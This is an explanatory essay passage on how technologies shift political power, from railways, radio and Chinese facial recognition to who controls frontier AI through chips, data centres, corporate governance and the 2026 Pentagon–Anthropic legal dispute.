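Technology can also change how many people a ruler needs. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army that grew too large could not feed itself or move quickly. Railways removed that limit in the nineteenth century, and armies eventually numbered in the millions. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision weapons let states deliver explosives from a distance, which made large armies less attractive.

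This challenges a familiar political explanation, that the French Revolution created the mass army by turning subjects into citizens who would fight for their nation. The researchers found little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point in the share of people that states mobilised. But the study covers only thirteen powers, and railways spread at the same time as factories, schools and nationalism, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Some of the data are also poor. Onorato and colleagues say in their source notes that they interpolated missing population figures, and that the figures for China after 1949 may exaggerate the size of its forces.

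An army's size can affect who holds power if rulers must bargain with the people they need to fight. Alesina, Reich and Riboni make this argument in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that when governments switched from mercenaries to conscripts, elites had to make the population willing to fight, so they provided more public services and took less for themselves. In their account, elites also tried to unify the population through nation-building, which could mean imposing one language or culture. Conscription may therefore have given ordinary people some bargaining power and also given the state a reason to make them more alike.

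Alesina and his co-authors date the switch to the late eighteenth century, before railways existed. If that date is right, railways enlarged a political change that had already begun.

### Radio in Germany

Irrigation and grain affected who held power over centuries, so it is hard to separate their effects from everything else that happened. Radio in Germany is a better test because control of it changed hands within weeks, while the transmitters and receivers stayed the same.

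Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with good and bad radio reception, which depended largely on the distance to a transmitter and the land in between. They followed these places through three periods:

1. Under the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler, the government introduced political news that favoured it. The Nazi vote was rising fast, from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, but it grew more slowly in areas with access to radio.
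2. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and radio began to broadcast for the Nazis. By the election on 5 March, less than five weeks later, the effect had reversed, and access to radio now helped the Nazi vote.
3. As the Nazis consolidated their dictatorship, radio helped them to recruit party members. It later encouraged attacks on Jews and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities.

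Places with good reception were more urban than others, and city voters differed from country voters in many ways. The reversal reduces this problem, because a fixed difference between two places cannot easily explain why radio first hurt the Nazis there and then helped them. It does not remove the problem entirely, because the Nazis were also beating and arresting their opponents before the March election, and the violence may have been worse in some of the places with good reception. A comparison between places also cannot show how Germany as a whole would have voted without radio.

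Radio had opposite effects under two governments, and its effect also depended on the audience. Nazi broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, but they reduced support for the Nazis' message where anti-Semitism had been weak.

This counts against any simple technological determinism. Someone who knew everything about radio in 1930 but nothing about German politics could not have predicted which side it would help. The result seems to support the view that technology is a neutral tool, since the equipment stayed the same and the direction of its effect depended on who used it.

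But the neutral-tool view does not explain why the change was so quick. Germany had thousands of newspapers with many owners and party loyalties, and the Nazis needed time to close them or force them to comply. The state already controlled broadcasting and had tightened its control in 1932, so whoever took over the government gained control of every station at once. A democratic government had built this system and used it to defend itself before the Nazis took it over.

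Radio did not require a state monopoly, since private companies owned most of the stations in the United States. The German case therefore supports Winner's claim about design better than his claim about inherent politics. People chose how to organise broadcasting, and their choice determined how much power would change hands with the chancellorship. Who used radio explains the direction of its political effect, and the way broadcasting was organised helps explain how strong that effect could be.

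### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is an early measurement of what AI does for an authoritarian government. The paper studies facial recognition in China, using news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 and a government database of nearly three million purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies, such as the police, and facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

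Unrest led the police to buy more, mostly in the next quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far figures typically lie from their average), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Because police buy facial recognition where people protest, a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. The researchers used the weather to get around this. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in the country, and it has nothing to do with what the police bought last year. A statistical procedure selected the combinations of weather that best predicted unrest. The researchers then asked whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in places where the police had already bought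 more AI. In simplified form, their main estimate is

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × (W × A) + other factors

where W is how favourable the weather is to unrest and A is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. Everything is in standard deviations from the average. With an average amount of AI, A is zero, and a one-unit rise in W adds 0.92 to unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, it adds only 0.69, about a quarter less.

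Buying cameras together with facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no detectable difference, which suggests the result does not merely reflect a competent or modern local government.

The result is fairly fragile. In the version above, the 0.23 figure meets only a loose standard of statistical significance, although it meets the usual one with the full set of controls. Nobody controlled the weather, but police chose how much facial recognition to buy, so places that bought more may also have become stricter in ways nobody measured. The study counts reported events, which can fall while anger grows. Beraja and his co-authors warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

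*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, extends the work with much more detailed data. The researchers used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and matched the results to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a block or two away.

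The researchers infer that visible cameras make people careful about where they protest, while facial recognition lets the police find organisers before a protest grows. These findings are associations, and they are weaker evidence of cause than the earlier study's because they don't make use of weather as it did. But both studies found that cameras had little effect across a whole city without software to identify the people in the pictures.

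Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make the most direct challenge in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that a government using AI to predict who will become a threat must choose between missing real opponents and accusing innocent people. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and judges 99% of people correctly. It will find about ten threats, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand flagged people will be a threat. The police can ignore most of the alarms, which makes the system useless, or pursue them and anger many loyal citizens.

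They offer China's pandemic controls as an example. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel. In 2022 officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the controls, and the government soon abandoned most of them. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop women from defying the dress code or prevent huge protests in January 2026. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence.

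They go too far in saying that better AI cannot solve the problem of false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, it would flag about ten innocent people, and roughly half of its alarms would be correct. They argue more convincingly that this accuracy is hard to reach because people change their behaviour to avoid detection. They also accept that AI is much more reliable at identifying a known suspect than at finding unknown opponents in a whole population. Facial recognition is often used to identify known suspects, so their argument is compatible with the finding that it reduces protests.

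Repression may also spoil the data that AI needs, because frightened people hide what they think and an AI model then has less to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same problem in Chinese censorship, where users avoid sensitive subjects or replace banned words with puns or similar-sounding words. This seriously limits software that infers opinions, but it limits facial recognition less, since a frightened person's face is still recognisable unless they cover it.

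The Chinese state has extended its use of AI well beyond cameras. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) argues that AI is turning the country's system of control into a "precision instrument" for managing the population. Minxin Pei, a political scientist who studies Chinese surveillance, puts more emphasis on organisation. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), he says that other authoritarian governments will gain real capabilities from Chinese equipment but will not match China without something like the Communist Party's organisation. If he is right, the same technology will change the balance of power more in some countries than in others.

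### Competition between societies

These studies leave determinism with a difficulty. If people can organise radio in several ways and surveillance depends on a party's organisation, why should technology push societies in any particular direction? The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an answer in a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism". He called it military–economic adaptationism, and it works roughly like natural selection:

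1. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves to use them.
2. They compete with one another in war and trade.
3. Those with more effective combinations grow richer and stronger. Their rivals copy them, fall behind or lose their independence.
4. In time, most of the remaining societies use the effective combination, even if nobody wanted the kind of society that came with it.

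This can happen without technology having a will or purpose. Every government may dislike the outcome and still find it too dangerous to be the only one refusing the technology.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603, kept tight control of gun-making, and Japanese guns changed little during two centuries without a major war. This carried little risk because few foreign powers threatened them. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Within about twenty years, a new government had ended the rule of the feudal lords, introduced conscription and opened a railway. Most of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, lost their privileges as a result.

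Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Researchers who study one invention over a few years see groups arguing over what to build, while those who compare many societies over centuries see most of them adopt similar technologies and institutions. This may be why the study of cereals looks much more deterministic than the study of radio.

The theory is hard to test, because anyone looking back can call whatever survived effective. A fair test would have to measure effectiveness in advance. What competition favours can also change. If Onorato and his co-authors are right, it favoured mass armies for about a century and then smaller ones, so any political gains that depended on mass conscription were not guaranteed to last.

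The second half of the study by Beraja and colleagues is evidence against the common hope that competition will work against autocracy because autocrats discourage innovation. They looked at companies that won their first police contract in places with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 49%, and some of the new products were for ordinary commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to begin exporting. Most of the new products were small improvements, and findings from one industry in one country are weak evidence about autocracy in general. But in this industry political control and innovation helped each other, so repression would not have put the government at a competitive disadvantage.

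### Who shares in the gains

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasize struggles within societies. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, they argue that workers share in the gains from new technology only if it makes extra workers more useful to employers and workers have enough power to claim part of the profit. They reject the idea that new technology eventually makes everyone better off.

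The first condition concerns how much an additional worker would produce, not average output per worker. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 shirts a day, and a new machine lets ten people make the same number. Output per worker has risen from 10 shirts to 100. But if the factory has no use for an eleventh worker, its owner has no reason to hire one or raise wages to attract one. A technology that creates new tasks for people has a better chance of raising wages.

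The second condition depends on what Acemoglu and Johnson call countervailing power, meaning organisations and institutions, such as trade unions, elections and a free press, that can stand up to those who control a technology. They argue that factories in early industrial England made their owners rich while most workers' pay barely rose for decades and their hours grew longer. Workers did better later in the nineteenth century, when industry created more new kinds of work and they gained unions and the vote. In the American South, the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, made cotton far more profitable. Enslaved people had no power to claim any of the gains, and slavery expanded.

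A dispute over a windmill shows the same thing on a small scale. Jocelin of Brakelond, a monk at Bury St Edmunds in England, recorded that a clergyman named Herbert built one in 1191, claiming that the wind was free to everyone. The abbot, who profited from the local mills, was furious and ordered his men to tear it down, but Herbert took it down himself before they arrived. Here a feudal lord decided who could have a mill, although Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord.

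Acemoglu and Johnson chose the many historical cases they rely on, and some of those cases have other possible explanations. For example, England's wages stagnated during long wars with France and rapid population growth, which could have held down living standards under any institutions. Their argument is most persuasive where similar technology had different results under different institutions, as radio did in Germany and the United States.

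Dafoe's theory and theirs are more compatible than they first appear. Competition may force a country to build railways without determining who owns them or how much the drivers earn. In the late nineteenth century, for example, republican France and the German Empire both had large railway networks and conscript armies. The theories differ mainly on how much sharing power weakens a society. If protecting workers and critics barely weakens a country, its people have plenty of choice, but if it makes the country much weaker, the country will eventually lose out to its rivals.

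The historical studies also raise a problem for Acemoglu and Johnson, because technology can change the countervailing powers their argument relies on. Irrigation seems to have strengthened landowners against everyone else, and railways made governments depend on millions of conscripts. Facial recognition appears to make it harder to gather in protest, which is often how people without a vote or a union put pressure on a government.

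## Who controls frontier AI?

In the studies of grain and irrigation, power went to people who could seize or withhold something that others needed. Frontier AI depends on several such things: chips, the data centres that house them, the weights of the leading models, and access to those models over the internet. Different companies and governments control each, and within the companies a few people decide whether to train or release a new model.

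### Chips

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest designer of AI chips, but it does not manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, as well as those that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. AI chips also need very fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

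A customer refused by TSMC or ASML would have almost nowhere else to go. But these companies want to sell, so governments have done most of the refusing. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips there. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers. In 2025 the US tightened its controls on one of these, the H20, and official exports paused.

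Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Refusing to sell can therefore weaken a supplier's control in the long run, because it gives the customer a reason to find or build a substitute.

The export rules also left Chinese developers free to rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

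This is structural power in Strange's sense. When a data centre in a third country has a local owner and a customer in Shanghai, the US government has little direct authority over either. But both need American-designed chips, and the US can set conditions on how buyers use those chips after export.

Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). A licence requirement may have a smaller effect than a total loss of access, since officials can grant licences and some suppliers may evade the rule.

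### Data centres

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI has to work out these shares indirectly:

1. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports.
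2. It divides the chips among buyers, using company disclosures, capital spending and its own research on large data centres. As Epoch AI explains in its methodology, it assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.
3. It converts the different chips into a common unit, the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

The conversion is

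H100 equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Google's seventh-generation chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. By this measure, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which Google had about 5 million.

Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, which also depends on memory, software and the task. Some of the sales figures are also uncertain. In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the five companies owned about two-thirds of the world's compute. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the finding that five companies own well over half.

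The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably makes little difference overall. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, which would be only about half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Rented compute, which the November rule targets, could matter more.

Much of the remaining compute belongs to smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave. Governments outside the US also promote "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI found that companies, not states, appear to own most of these projects. Data centre owners may also share ownership with outside investors, and Epoch AI assigns ownership informally in such cases.

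More recent figures track where chips are located rather than who owns them. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI compute had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Because these figures measure location, they do not mean that Chinese companies have doubled their share. Bogaart and colleagues also reported that new compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, more than half of the compute in existence at the end of 2026 will have arrived that year, and the ownership shares from 2025 may already be out of date.

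### Owning compute and using it

The owner of a data centre can turn customers away, raise its prices or keep the chips for its own models. But the companies that own the most compute do not always train the leading models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute, and some of it therefore runs Claude, an Anthropic model that competes with Google's own.

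Google and Meta also use much of their compute for other purposes. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Meta needs a great deal to choose the posts and advertisements people see. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
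|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by then were running. The main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips take three months to install, which leaves about 16 million in operation, of which the five developers used about 38%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share rises to about half.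 Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half. Smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generators and scientific models probably account for much of the rest.

The leading developers may soon use much more. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world total triples. Their share after t years is

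share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Growth at that rate would soon become extremely expensive, so this is not a forecast. Total spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. But the two companies are spending heavily. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

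A collapse in AI spending could also concentrate control. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first.

A developer that rents compute depends on its suppliers, but it can reduce their power by renting from several. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and in 2026 it also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a direct competitor, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

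Some companies that rent computing power to AI developers also finance them. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Google can tie $30 billion of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Suppliers also depend on Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and suppliers that build data centres for a customer of that size would suffer if it could not pay.

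### Models and access

Few companies train the largest models. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google developed the seven models with the highest estimated training compute. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so Anthropic's absence from that list is weak evidence that it uses less compute. Its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability in November 2026, scoring 174 against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months.

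A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off its customers. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, let the company end a school's access at any time "at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse, without first having to prove it.

A developer's power to cut off access matters less when customers have alternatives. A school that loses access to Claude can buy a similar service from OpenAI or Google, or use an open-weight model. A company whose product depends on something only Claude does well has much less choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, so a customer may need permission from both the cloud company and the developer.

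### Anthropic: a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic became publicly traded in November 2026, but its public shareholders have little say in how it is run. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic argued that this legal form was not enough, because it lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it, so it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

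Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes two special classes of stock that divide control of the company. The trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board (four of seven seats). The seven co-founders hold the other, a single share, through a company they own together. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, so the founders effectively fill those seats.

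Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the vote, so they cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that normally has no vote. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. That share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days.

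The trust elects most of the directors, but its majority depends on one seat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and the company's employees then decide by vote. If the trust loses the seat, it has only three of the seven directors. This helps explain Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

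An empty seat can have the same effect. In October 2026, before the listing, the pseudonymous writer loops pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had left one of its four seats empty. That left three directors on each side, and under the rules at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The trust itself can also be changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described a "failsafe" that allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to amend it without the trustees' consent. Outside shareholders have a harder time defending the trust. They can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must keep that stake throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*).

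The trustees have no general veto over new models. Under the company's safety policy, which Sharma describes, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks and whether its plans to develop or release the model are acceptable. The company needs explicit approval from both the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already impose similar risks.

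The board could still stop a training run or a release, because Delaware law gives directors authority over a company's business. It could order the chief executive to stop and dismiss him if he refused. But Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), had seen no explicit requirement that a decision about releasing a dangerous model go to the board. The trust can intervene mainly by replacing directors and waiting for the new board to act, which could easily take longer than a product launch.

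### OpenAI: what happened when a board used its power

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to do so, but more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, the company's main investor and cloud provider, and other investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

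An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a board could stop a dangerous model, but it does show that a board can have the authority to make a decision without the power to enforce it. OpenAI's researchers had no vote on the decision, but they forced the board to back down because the company could not operate without them and they had somewhere else to go.

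In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all its directors.

After an internal group assesses a model's risks, the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether it is safe enough to release. But under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's power over releases is more direct than that of Anthropic's trust.

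The committee's independence is less certain. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces his conflict of interest.

The agreement may also change. A legal scholar quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. If the committee halted an important release, it might face the same pressure from employees and investors that the board faced in 2023.

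### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three leading developers belong to larger companies that have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has super-voting rights (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*), which give him a majority of the votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have roughly half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, although neither is chief executive. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

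At each company, senior managers can cancel a training run or a release, and the board can order them to. But at Meta and SpaceX, a director who blocks a model against the controlling shareholder's wishes can expect to be replaced. Page and Brin would have nearly as much influence over Alphabet's directors if they voted together. The controlling shareholders can therefore stop a model quickly, but other people inside these companies have little chance of stopping one that those shareholders want to build.

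### Models that companies keep for themselves

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Sharma notes that Anthropic's prospectus allows for delaying a model, restricting access to it or withholding it from general use. In April 2026, the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

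Market share understates the difference in access between a developer and everyone else, because sales figures cover only the models that customers can buy. Two companies with equal sales may have very different models in their own laboratories, and outsiders usually cannot test those models. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and its becoming available to others. If a developer never releases a model, the lag lasts until someone else builds an equivalent.

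A developer can use this time to build its next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve users. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals. If that works, a lead of a few months inside the company could grow before any customer notices it.

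A veto over releases gives only limited control over a model. If OpenAI's safety committee halts a release, the public cannot use the model, but the company may still be able to use it for research. Preventing that would require stopping the training run or restricting the model's use inside the company. In most cases that decision belongs to the chief executive, or to a board willing to overrule him.

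## Do companies or governments have the final say over frontier AI?

A company's chief executive usually decides whether to train or release a model. A government may be able to overrule that decision by law, or it can use its position as a customer to pressure the company. The US government put that kind of pressure on Anthropic in 2026, and the courts are still deciding whether it acted lawfully.

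### The Pentagon's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to *US court suspends Pentagon sanctions against Anthropic* (Kapoor, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. They banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a human making the decision.

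In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can already buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers, and an AI model could combine these into a profile of almost anyone.

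On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

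Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have threatened Anthropic's access to compute, because two of its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, also sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

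Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

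| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law dating from 2010, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: an injunction suspends the designation and Trump's order | 8 April: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
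| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins most of its claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |
| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had not met the terms of the 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change Claude's behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using.

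The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based largely on the company's public criticism. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had no authority to make contractors boycott it. She rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

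Her findings show that Anthropic has little technical control over a model it has delivered. It cannot see how the military uses Claude, so its two bans are contractual promises it cannot enforce through the software. Its remaining influence comes from deciding how to train the next model and whether to supply it.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg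 Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

In September the same two judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 law (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). They also found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

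Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that the decision widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position (CCIA, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The full court had not said by 20 November whether it would take the case. Morse expects it to, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

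If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business. That would protect most of Anthropic's revenue while letting the government exclude a supplier whose terms it dislikes.

### Who should set the limits on military use?

The government's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier can forbid lawful uses of a technology that the military depends on, it helps set military policy without being accountable for the results. Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban, which a commander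 facing incoming missiles may not have time to do.

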